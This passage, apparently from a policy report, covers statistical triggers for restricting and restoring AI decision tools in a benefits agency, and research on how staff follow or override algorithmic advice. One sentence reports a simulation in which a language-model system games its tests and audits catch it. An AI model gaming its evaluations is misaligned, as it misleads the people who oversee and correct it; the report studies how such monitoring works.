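C(250, i) is the number of ways to choose i claims out of 250. The probability is 92.1 percent for 17 errors and 95.3 percent for 18, so amber begins at 18. The probability first exceeds 99.99 percent at 27 errors, where red begins. In the constructed example, monthly benefits have a limit of 4 percent, so amber would begin at 15 errors and red at 23.

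The example agency could attach these restrictions to the zones:

| Zone | Errors in 250 claims | Restriction in that segment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 17 | None |
| Amber | 18 to 26 | Expanded human review of every recommended denial |
| Red | 27 or more | Shadow running, unless staff alone would do worse |

A tool that decides cases by itself would move to recommendation-only mode in the amber zone as well. If a tool reaches the red zone but staff alone would do worse, the agency should keep the expanded review and find out whether an earlier version did better.

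How often a tool lands in each zone depends on its true error rate:

| True error rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 92.1% | 7.9% | under 0.1% |
| 8% | 28.7% | 64.3% | 6.9% |
| 13% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 87.2% |

The zones work well at the extremes, but a tool at 8 percent, well over the limit, would still pass more than a quarter of its audits. A trigger based on one audit of this size can't do much better, for the same reason that the Committee couldn't find a good single cut-off.

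### Repeated looks

These probabilities are for a single audit. If the agency audits a new sample every month, a tool exactly at the limit has a 63 percent chance of leaving the green zone at least once in a year, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of reaching red. The agency should therefore choose an amber restriction that it can tolerate imposing by mistake, but it can treat a red result as real.

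Repeatedly testing the same growing sample causes a similar problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated a school trial in which the treatment had no effect. The simulated researchers compared two groups of pupils 100 times as the groups grew from 10 to 1,000, using an ordinary test at the 5 percent level each time. They found a false effect at some point in 37.6 percent of trials. In a similar simulation in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), an analyst repeated the test after every new observation, and the false-alarm rate reached about 24 percent after 200 observations. Ten equally spaced tests would give a rate of about 19 percent, and testing forever would make a false alarm certain.

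An agency can avoid this by fixing the number of looks in advance and dividing the acceptable risk among them. It can also use a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe such tests as betting against the tool. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each claim by

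(probability of this result if the tool is failing) ÷ (probability of this result if the tool is at the limit)

Suppose "failing" means an error rate of 13 percent and the limit is 5 percent. Each error multiplies the score by 2.6 (0.13 ÷ 0.05), and each correct recommendation multiplies it by about 0.916 (0.87 ÷ 0.95). The auditor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the acceptable false-alarm risk of 5 percent. If the true error rate is 5 percent or lower, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Six errors in the first 30 claims would bring it to 37 and trigger the alarm. If the true rate were 13 percent, the alarm would come after about 70 claims on average, so the agency wouldn't have to wait for all 250.

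Zhou and colleagues designed their method for auditors who choose the next group to test after seeing earlier results. In some of their experiments, the method reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Passing an audit shows that the tool is sound in every group only if the auditor's search would have found any weak group.

An agency can also limit the chance that a trigger will raise a false alarm at any point in its life. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers developers who release changes to a language-model system based on test scores and later audit a random sample of those changes against real outcomes. The audit results can trigger a return to the earlier system, with the lifetime chance of a false alarm limited to 5 percent. In a simulation, the trigger fired falsely in 2.5 percent of runs. When the system began to game its tests, an audit rate of 40 percent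 detected this in 96 percent of runs. A cheaper monitor that used only results from ordinary experiments detected it in 1.7 percent.

Monitors of incoming data can also give false alarms when batches are small. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested several of them for 30 days on data that did not change. The population stability index, a common measure, raised an alarm nearly every day when there were fewer than 200 cases a day.

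### Small increases that last

The zones treat each audit separately, so they are slow to reveal a small but lasting increase. If the tool's error rate on standard claims rose from 3 to 5 percent, most audits would still come out green. A cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the excess from one audit to the next. The method belongs to statistical process control, which manufacturers developed and hospitals now use as well, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). Roy and colleagues give the formula as:

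C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (S_t − μ₀) − κ)

Here S_t is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal value, and κ is an allowance for small deviations. The agency raises an alarm when C_t reaches a threshold h. Because the sum can't fall below zero, several good months don't offset a later deterioration.

At a 3 percent error rate, the agency expects 7.5 errors in 250 standard claims. With an allowance of 2.5, it adds each month's errors minus 10 to the running sum. With h = 10, the chart might develop like this:

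| Month | Errors found | Errors minus 10 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 10: alarm |

No month comes close to the 18 errors at which the amber zone begins, yet the chart raises an alarm in the sixth month.

With a threshold of 10, a tool that stays at 3 percent would cause a false alarm roughly once in a hundred years, but an increase to 5 percent would take about four and a half months to detect. Lowering the threshold to 5 would cut the delay to about two and a half months but produce a false alarm every five or six years. An agency monitoring 20 segments would then have a false alarm every three or four months. At VA's pace of updates, even the shorter delay would be longer than the time a version of the tool stays in use, so the agency would also have to work out which version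 caused the alarm.

These figures assume that the agency knows the normal error rate and how much it varies. Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM that tracked the gap in error rates between simulated patients who had Medicaid or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. At their main threshold, it missed 8 of 48 real changes and raised 27 false alarms. Missed changes and false alarms depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease being predicted. A threshold that works in one population may therefore fail in another, so an agency should set the threshold h for each segment using that segment's own audits.

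### Would a different decision be better now?

Even a real increase in errors doesn't always mean that the agency should change the operating mode. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose raising an alarm only if

expected cost of the current decision − expected cost of the best alternative > tolerance

They illustrate this with police districts. If demand grows evenly across a city, the data change but the old boundary between two districts is still the best one. If demand moves from one neighbourhood to another, the boundary should move too. An ordinary test for changes in the data could raise an alarm in both cases.

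The method first infers what the planners cared about from their original decision. It then uses half of the new data to find the best alternative and the other half to test whether that alternative is better by more than the tolerance. The inference assumes that the original decision was the best at the time. If an agency gave too little weight to wrongful denials when it introduced a tool, the test would also give them too little weight. The example agency can skip the inference because it has already decided that a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful award.

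For translated claims, the errors that remain after review cause 33.5 units of harm per 100 claims (6.5 wrongful denials × 5, plus 1 wrongful award). Withdrawing the tool would reduce this to 26 units if staff working alone wrongly denied 4 percent of claims, but increase it to 81 units if they wrongly denied 15 percent.

If withdrawal were the only alternative and staff had the 15 percent rate, the test would not flag a problem, even though 130 people a month were wrongly losing a benefit. The test is therefore better suited to choosing a restriction than to deciding when one should start. The error limit should trigger the restriction.

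### Triggers that need no statistics

Some faults are obvious before anyone has audited a claim. If the tax office's data feed breaks and the income field arrives empty, the tool may recommend denying claims from thousands of people within a day. A count of empty fields would reveal the fault at once, and the agency should stop using the affected recommendations until the feed works again. Reinstating an earlier version of the tool wouldn't help, because it would receive the same empty fields.

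Missing data can also make a tool look better than it is. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a day on which a bank can't calculate its loss or its forecast counts as an exception, so the bank can't improve its record by losing data. Similarly, if the file for a sampled claim has disappeared, an agency could count the claim as an error toward the trigger but leave it out of the published error rate.

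Bad data can also make a correct model fail a test. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated checks of whether a medical model's predicted risks matched what happened to patients. A standard test wrongly rejected a correct model 5 percent of the time. The rate rose to 12 percent when one record in a thousand was corrupted, and to 63 percent when ten were. A failed test alone doesn't show whether staff need to clean the data or rebuild the model.

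The Basel Committee asked banks to explain every exception. The causes it lists include bad luck, imprecise models and basic faults, such as a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. The agency should sort its audited errors by cause too. But it shouldn't wait for the results before restricting the tool, because a wrongful denial does the same harm whether the model or the data caused it.

A single grave error can also be enough to start a restriction, because it may expose a fault that affects every similar case. If the tool recommends ending a living person's pension because it has read a relative's death certificate as theirs, it has probably done the same to others. That is a reason to act even though one error is almost no evidence about the error rate, since a tool at the 5 percent limit would make 12 or 13 in an audit of 250 claims. The agency can list grave errors in advance and,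 when one occurs, pause the tool for that type of claim while staff search for more. Without a list, managers will have to decide what counts as grave after an error has happened, when they have most reason to play it down.

### Evidence for lifting a restriction

The simplest rule, lifting a restriction after one green audit, could restore a tool that still makes too many errors. A tool with a true error rate of 8 percent would have a 29 percent chance of having its restriction lifted each month and a 64 percent chance within three months. It would then probably fail the next audit. Staff would have to change how they work every few weeks, and claimants would be treated differently depending on the month they applied.

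Bank supervisors prevent this by setting a higher threshold for regaining permission to use a risk model than for losing it. One of the Basel Committee's tests compares the daily profits and losses in a trading desk's risk model with those from the bank's pricing systems. A desk loses permission to use its model if the correlation between the two falls below 0.70. To regain it, the desk must have a correlation above 0.80, pass a second test of how similar the two sets of figures are, and have stayed within its limit on exceptions for the past 12 months. A desk that recovers from 0.65 to 0.75 therefore still can't use its model, while one that slips from 0.85 to 0.75 can keep using its model but must hold extra capital.

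The example agency could do the same by lifting a restriction only if the whole 95 percent interval for the error rate is below the 5 percent limit. With three months of audits, or 750 claims, this allows at most 25 errors, or 3.3 percent. The amber zone begins at 7.2 percent, and if the error rate falls between these two figures, the tool stays in its current mode.

| True error rate | Returns after one month under the simple rule | Returns after three months under the stricter rule |
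|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 5% | 92% | 2% |
| 8% | 29% | under 0.1% |

There are good reasons to ask for more evidence here than for imposing the restriction. The tool has already failed once, so the agency has less reason to trust it than when it was new. The developer may also try several repairs, and each attempt is another chance for a bad version to pass. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives the probability that at least one bad version passes in G attempts as

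1 − (1 − η)^G

where η is the chance that a single bad version passes. If η is 5 percent, the probability is 40 percent after ten attempts.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives each new attempt a smaller share of the total acceptable risk. With a total of 5 percent and only one measure to test, the first attempt gets about 3 percent, the second 0.8 percent and the third 0.3 percent. The developer can't restart the count after a rejection or a rollback. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system stays as it is.

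A rule this cautious needs a lot of data. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed updates, some helpful and some harmful. The rule never accepted a harmful update. With an unbiased evaluator, it accepted only 53 percent of the helpful ones when there were 5,000 audited cases for each update and measure and another 5,000 to check the evaluator. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. The example agency receives only 2,000 translated claims a month, so it would never finish testing one repair before the next arrived.

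Waiting also harms claimants if the repair has worked. Suppose the new version wrongly recommends denial in only 3 percent of translated claims and reviewers correct half of those errors. Then 30 people a month would be wrongly refused a benefit. If the agency instead keeps the tool in shadow mode and staff wrongly refuse 4 percent of claims, 80 people a month would be wrongly refused. If staff wrongly refuse 15 percent, the total would be 300, so each month of unnecessary delay would add 270 wrongful refusals. Staff also spend about 3,000 hours a month deciding these claims without the tool's help.

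The argument for strict evidence is therefore strong when staff do the work well. If they do it badly, the argument is weaker and the agency could relax the rule, but it would do better to collect the evidence faster. Auditing 750 translated claims in one month instead of three would take about 1,125 hours, not counting second readings, which is much less work than it could save. The faster audit would also make it easier to separate results from different versions.

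### HAIF's rules for promotion and demotion

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, makes the difference between restriction and restoration explicit. It assigns each type of task to one of four tiers. In the lowest tier, a person does the work with help from the AI. In the second, a person reviews all of the AI's output, and in the third, only a sample. In the highest, people mainly handle exceptions.

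To move up, a task needs at least 3, 5 or 8 work cycles at its current tier, depending on the step. Its error rate must be below the tier's threshold, with no critical errors in that time. The team must also confirm that it has the staff for the new tier's checks. With two-week cycles, as in Bara's example of a software team, a task would take at least 32 weeks to get from the lowest tier to the highest.

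Demotion is immediate after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the threshold, or when the team no longer has enough people to check the output. Any team member can start a demotion without approval. Bara argues that organisations under pressure tend to hand over more and more work, and that easy demotion counteracts this.

Waiting for two bad cycles is a sensible protection against bad luck. In any two consecutive monthly audits of 250 claims, a tool exactly at the 5 percent limit would have a 0.6 percent chance of reaching the amber line both times, while a tool at 8 percent would have about a 50 percent chance. The trigger for a shortage of reviewers is also useful, because expanded human review can't work without enough people to do it.

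Counting cycles is a weaker basis for promotion, because a task that comes up ten times per cycle could move up after only 30 cases, and 30 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 10 percent. An agency should count audited claims instead. It might also let any caseworker pause a tool but require a named official to confirm the pause within a day or two, since a pause in a large agency affects thousands of people.

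HAIF is a proposal, and Bara describes its thresholds as estimates that still need testing in practice. HAIF is also based on the assumption that moving work back to people is the safe choice. In a benefits agency, that depends on how well staff decide cases without the tool.

### Switching when both modes have a cost

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as one of weighing costs over time. In its model, either a person directs the work with AI assistance or the AI works alone. The person costs more but can check for errors. The aim is to get the best result after subtracting the costs of work, checking, risk and each switch between modes.

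In the model, an error can also make others more likely for a while. Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of AI agents, including 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of a second set of tasks. In both, taking recent errors into account improved predictions of later ones. A tool that handles each claim separately can't build on its own earlier mistakes as an agent can, but its errors can still cluster, for example when an office scans a week of documents badly. Random sampling keeps the zone probabilities valid for that month, but the result may be a poor guide to the next one.

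In simulations, a policy that learned when to switch did better than leaving either the person or the AI in control throughout, but its behaviour depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the AI in control, a person was in control 0.9 percent of the time when errors triggered few further errors, and 73.6 percent when this effect was three times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut the person's share of time in control from 76.0 to 13.7 percent.

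In the model, a higher switching fee made the policy stay longer in whichever mode it began. A gap between the limits for restricting and restoring a tool has the same effect. The gap would be justified even if the agency knew the exact error rate, because the agency should not change modes for a gain smaller than the cost of retraining staff and changing procedures. The model also supports continuing the checks for a time after quality has recovered, because a recent cluster of errors makes more errors likely.

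These results come from simulations in which the researchers chose how well human checking works. The model can't serve as an emergency stop, because it controls how likely a switch is at each moment, not exactly when it happens. It also assumes that the supervisor sees each error at once. With a delay, such as when an agency learns of errors from an audit weeks later, errors could build up before the person took over. Yan and colleagues expect that this would make sustained checking more valuable.

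## What changes when the tool may only recommend?

Recommendation-only mode is a large change for a tool that used to decide claims alone. It would change nothing in the constructed example, where the tool already only recommends. Reviewers would still see the faulty advice and miss 130 wrongful denials a month on translated claims.

Staff can also make things worse by rejecting good advice. The example tool correctly recommends granting 1,180 translated claims a month. If staff turned 5 percent of those into refusals, they would add 59 wrongful denials to the 130 they failed to catch. At 11 percent, the added denials would cancel out the entire benefit of having people decide. An agency therefore needs to know how often automation bias leads staff to accept bad advice and which advice they override.

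### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence comes from a software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Hotline staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The highest-risk calls get a "mandatory" label, and staff can decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval. For some time, the fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so staff saw wrong scores.

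De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and compare them with staff decisions. Staff investigated 66 percent of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that had the label because of the fault. Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, because more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

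Staff were clearly not following the score blindly. But they still investigated more than half of the families mistakenly given the mandatory label, and the gap between 57 and 66 percent is modest. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. The study measured error against the score the model should have given, so it can't show whether staff notice when the model itself is wrong. The example agency's tool probably has that kind of fault, since it receives the translated documents and misjudges them.

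### How much does advice change decisions?

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge received the assessment only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported on the first 1,891 cases. Judges released 705 of 943 people on a signed promise when they did not have the assessment, and 705 of 948 when they did. The assessment also had no clear overall effect on missed court dates or new crimes.

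The total number of releases can stay the same while decisions in individual cases change. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the data and found that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when they had not seen it and 75.5 percent when they had, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The share of wrong decisions stayed the same. The tool therefore had some influence on judges without making them more accurate, and a court that counted only total releases would have missed that influence.

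Other trials found that advice helped. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a risk score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 4,681 families, in which teams could choose to consult a score and did so in at least 73 percent of decisions. Access to the score improved children's wellbeing. Agencies can fairly cite these results against critics who call advisory tools useless or assume that staff will misuse them.

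Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, made much less use of their score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 referrals. Some teams had access to a score, but they opened it only after discussing the family and reaching a view. The score changed the final decision in just two cases, and scores and decisions showed no association in a statistical test.

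In the transcripts, staff dismissed scores they disagreed with, arguing that the model gave too much weight to a family's history or to factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a case with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past". These objections were often reasonable, since the model had no information from the current report. But staff never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. They also ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless".

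*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 college admissions applications. The researchers built two equally defensible models, which gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, and randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95 percent interval about −0.2 to 1.1), which is not statistically significant. Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise their chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect, but the effect could still be big enough to matter to applicants.

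*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on judges and concludes that risk scores have had modest effects at most, with no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing faded over time. But most of the tools reviewed are simple statistical scores, so the conclusion may not apply to a language model that writes a persuasive summary of a file.

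In one small study that did use a language model, *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), 15 people did hiring, finance or legal tasks with a chatbot while a hidden observer sometimes degraded its answers. After each answer, the researchers estimated the person's trust, mainly from whether they accepted the answer and partly from their ratings. The estimate did not change in 16 of 25 episodes of degradation. Ding and colleagues designed the study to test their software and caution against generalising from it. The estimate also depends on weights they chose, so an unchanged value doesn't prove that a participant missed the flaw.

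The software also displayed a warning to verify the output when a participant seemed to trust the chatbot too much. The warning alone left measured trust unchanged in 21 of 26 cases. This evidence is thin, but it gives no reason to expect a similar warning to work for an agency that keeps recommendations on screen after finding a fault.

### Are overrides better than the advice?

People who often override a tool may still be exercising poor judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the tool in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

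The researchers asked whether each judge did better than the tool would have done if it had released the same share of people. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who differed from the tool only in preferring to release more people would do as well as the tool on this test. The researchers had to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released, which they could do because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

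On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When judges overrode the tool, 10 percent of them did better than it and 90 percent did worse. Nearly 70 percent did no better than random choice. The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overrode the tool about equally often, so a supervisor could not have told them apart by their override rates. The better judges made good use of information the tool lacked. The weaker ones gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

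The Dane County results seem to contradict this, because the tool alone tended to do worse than the judges there. But the two studies examined different tools and tested them differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool by its actual recommendations, which were often harsher than the judges' decisions and would have imposed cash bail on more people who posed no risk. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before comparing the judges with the tool. Judges may therefore be good at correcting a tool that is too harsh overall and still be worse than it at ranking people by risk. This means agency staff can partly correct a badly chosen cut-off, but their overrides of individual recommendations may do more harm than good.

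Decision-makers may also override the tool more often for some groups than for others. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An agency should therefore measure overrides by segment and have auditors decide a sample of the overridden cases.

### Why the results differ

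Staff can correct advice only if they have another source of information. When the score in Allegheny County was wrong, staff could still hear the call and look up the correct records. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report included some facts the tool didn't use, but most judges used them badly.

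De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that having learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived also helped the hotline staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) supports this, finding that newer workers' decisions at a child-abuse hotline followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without it. The protection may therefore weaken as experienced staff leave. But experience isn't enough, because the better and worse bail judges had about the same amount.

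Workload has less predictable effects. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found contradictory results on automation bias in the studies they reviewed. Overloaded people sometimes accept whatever the system recommends and sometimes stop using it. Overrides also depend on which resources are available. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, inferred the usual assignment rule from past data and found that homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis departed from it more often when places in scarce housing opened up.

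Recommendation-only mode itself adds to reviewers' workload if the tool used to act alone. Suppose it had decided all 18,000 standard claims in the example. Spending even five minutes on each claim would take 1,500 hours a month, the work of more than eleven full-time staff. If the agency hired no one, reviewers would have less time for each claim, and a catch rate measured before the change would overstate the share of errors they catch.

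Staff also respond to the risk of blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, possibly because a judge who follows a recommendation is less open to blame if the person reoffends. In Douglas County, both changed decisions were cautious ones, towards looking further into a child's situation. In a benefits agency where managers punish overpayments but rarely hear about wrongful refusals, staff have a reason to accept a recommended denial and to question a recommended grant.

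### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that such policies can do harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
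2. This condition protects the public only if people can recognise bad advice and override it well.
3. The evidence suggests that they generally can't.
4. The requirement therefore makes a flawed tool look safe and lets an agency adopt it without fixing the flaws.
5. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green concludes that the burden of proof should move from frontline staff to institutions. An agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification and evidence before the agency may go ahead.

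The hotline study partly contradicts the third premise, because trained staff with access to the records corrected some wrong scores in real decisions. The bail study supports the premise for most judges but not all. The premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about people, but it is a sensible default for an agency that hasn't measured how often its own staff catch wrong scores.

The fourth premise applies even if staff catch half of the errors, because a formal requirement for human review can make the other half easier for an agency to tolerate. This is a particular danger when an agency adopts recommendation-only mode after finding that the tool exceeds its limit. Requiring a signature lets the agency keep the tool and report that it has acted. On the fifth premise, staff can reasonably object to being blamed for advice they had no time to check. Who is legally responsible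 is a separate question.

Agencies have a good answer to part of this argument. Staff without a tool also make mistakes, and outcomes in the two child-welfare trials were better when staff had a tool's advice. A rule against every tool with imperfect oversight would have excluded those tools. But each agency supported its claim with a randomised trial, which is close to what Green asks for.

### How to present the advice

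Some agencies have staff record their own decision before they see the tool's recommendation. This protects them from bad advice, but the Douglas County transcripts suggest that it also reduces the influence of good advice. If staff almost never revise their first judgement, the final error rate will be close to the baseline for staff working without the tool, so the design suits segments in which staff do well alone. It also gives the agency a record of first judgements, which are a useful if imperfect guide to that baseline.

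A weaker measure is to leave the decision field empty. If the form arrives with "deny" already filled in, a reviewer needs one click to agree but several to disagree. The agency can show the evidence the tool found without its proposed answer. Albright found that an explicit recommendation affects judges separately from the prediction behind it, so removing the recommendation should reduce the tool's influence even if the score stays on screen. However, none of these studies tested an empty field directly.

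Many systems ask for a reason only when staff override the tool, which also makes it easier to agree. The hotline's approval rule had a similar effect, although staff still declined to investigate a third of the calls labelled mandatory. Asking for a reason whether staff agree or override removes the difference. It also counters a habit seen in Douglas County, where the team stopped discussing a case when the score matched its view. The reason should cite a document in the file, because staff can otherwise paste in the tool's own explanation. At two minutes each, writing reasons for all 6,200 recommended denials in the example would take about 207 hours a month. Requiring them for all 20,000 claims would take 667 hours, nearly as much as the monthly audit.

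An agency can test the effect of any of these designs by copying the method used in Dane County. It would show the advice on even-numbered claims, withhold it on the rest, and have auditors decide a sample from both groups. Some agencies get such a comparison by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county whose case-management system could display a risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones.

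### Permission in one direction

Under one-way permission, the tool may support a decision in the person's favour but not one against them. Several US states have rules of this kind for health insurance, of varying strictness. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health plans to use AI when they review requests for treatment, but AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other qualified health professional must make that decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and exercise independent judgement. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

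It is less clear whether a physician may read an AI recommendation to deny before signing the denial. California's rule gives the physician the authority to decide but doesn't clearly rule out the tool's influence. The word "partly" in the Texas law, read plainly, goes further and would cover a recommendation that contributed to the denial. Arizona's rule depends on how independent the medical director's judgement is in practice, which a regulator can hardly tell from a signature.

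Under the stricter version in the constructed example, the tool would keep recommending grants, and staff would decide the other 800 translated claims without any recommendation. Of those 800, 260 should be granted. If staff alone wrongly refuse 80 of all 2,000 translated claims (4 percent), they wrongly refuse one in 18 of the 1,440 that should be granted. At that rate, they would wrongly refuse about 14 of the 260. The table also assumes that staff accept the tool's recommended grants and, under the current arrangement, its correct denials.

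| | Tool recommends both ways | One-way, staff alone wrongly refuse 4% | One-way, staff alone wrongly refuse 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials a month | 130 | 14 | 54 |
| Wrongful awards a month | 20 | 136 | 136 |
| Units of harm | 670 | 206 | 406 |

Wrongful awards rise because staff no longer get the tool's correct advice to deny. Total harm still falls in both cases, since the agency counts a wrongful denial as five times as bad as a wrongful award. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because claims that confuse the tool may also be harder for people, but wrongful denials would return to 130 only if staff wrongly denied half of the 260. Deciding the 800 claims from scratch would take about 1,200 hours a month.

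If the tool withholds a recommendation only when it would have recommended denial, staff will soon learn to read a missing recommendation as a recommendation to deny. The agency can make that inference less reliable by also withholding some grant recommendations. If it withheld 400 of the 1,200 grant recommendations, a third of the claims without a visible recommendation would be ones the tool had recommended granting.

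One-way permission requires agreement on which outcome is favourable. The favourable outcome is clear for a benefit or a medical treatment, but not for a child-welfare referral, because an unnecessary investigation harms a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger.

### Influence without a decision

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which covers injuries regardless of fault, lets software do more than recommend, but only in the claimant's favour. Since 2018 it has used statistical models to approve straightforward claims automatically. The models can't decline a claim, and the rest go to staff. The agency has a strong case for this, because most people with a simple injury get a quick answer and nobody is refused by software. But the sorting may still influence staff, since a caseworker who knows that a claim didn't qualify for automatic approval may look for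 a reason to refuse it. ACC could test for this by sending staff a random sample of claims the models would have approved, mixed in with the others and unmarked.

An AI summary can influence a case without recommending anything. The UK Home Office has tested one tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that finds and summarises information about applicants' home countries. Its 2025 evaluation reported that the first tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the second saved 37. About 9 percent of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot.

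The Home Office argues that officials still make every decision and that faster decisions help people waiting for asylum. Both points are fair, since long waits do real harm. Critics answer that the person who decides may no longer know what the applicant said. An official can override a recommendation, but when a summary leaves out a threat or gets a date wrong, the official has to read the transcript to notice. If the tool saves time because officials read less of the transcript, it removes the check that was supposed to make it safe. Because the faulty summaries were removed, the pilot also can't show how often officials would have caught them.

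The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. An AI case summary that omits an allegation could let a dangerous person work with children, and one that omits a retraction could end an innocent person's career. Limiting the tool to one kind of outcome would not help, because the summary doesn't recommend an outcome.

Summaries need a different kind of safeguard. Each statement can link to the passage it comes from, which makes a false statement easy to check but doesn't reveal an omission. To find omissions, the agency has to give some officials the full file without the summary and compare their decisions with those of officials who used the summary. Until it has done so, the summary is safest as an index to the parts of the file that officials still have to read.

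### Which failures can the mode contain?

Recommendation-only mode works best against errors that are obvious from the file. It also slows the effects of a sudden failure, because thousands of wrong recommendations can't take effect overnight. The assessment below assumes that staff have the original file and enough time to read it.

| Failure | Does the mode contain it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A data feed breaks and the tool recommends thousands of denials in a day | Mostly | Nothing takes effect until a person acts, and the missing data are visible |
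| The tool treats a living person as dead | Usually | Other documents in the file contradict it |
| The tool is too harsh in every segment | Partly | Judges in Dane County were more lenient than their tool |
| The error rate rises from 3 to 5 percent | No | No individual reviewer sees enough cases to notice |
| The tool relies on a faulty translation | No, unless staff get a new translation | The reviewer reads the same wrong text |
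| A summary leaves out a key fact | Only if staff also read the source | Nothing on the screen reveals the omission |
| The tool shares a bias with its reviewers | No | The wrong recommendation looks right to them |

A caseworker who handles 150 claims a month would receive four or five wrongly recommended denials at a 3 percent error rate and seven or eight at 5 percent. Even a caseworker who recognised every error would have trouble telling from one month's work whether the rate had changed, so only the audit can detect such a change.

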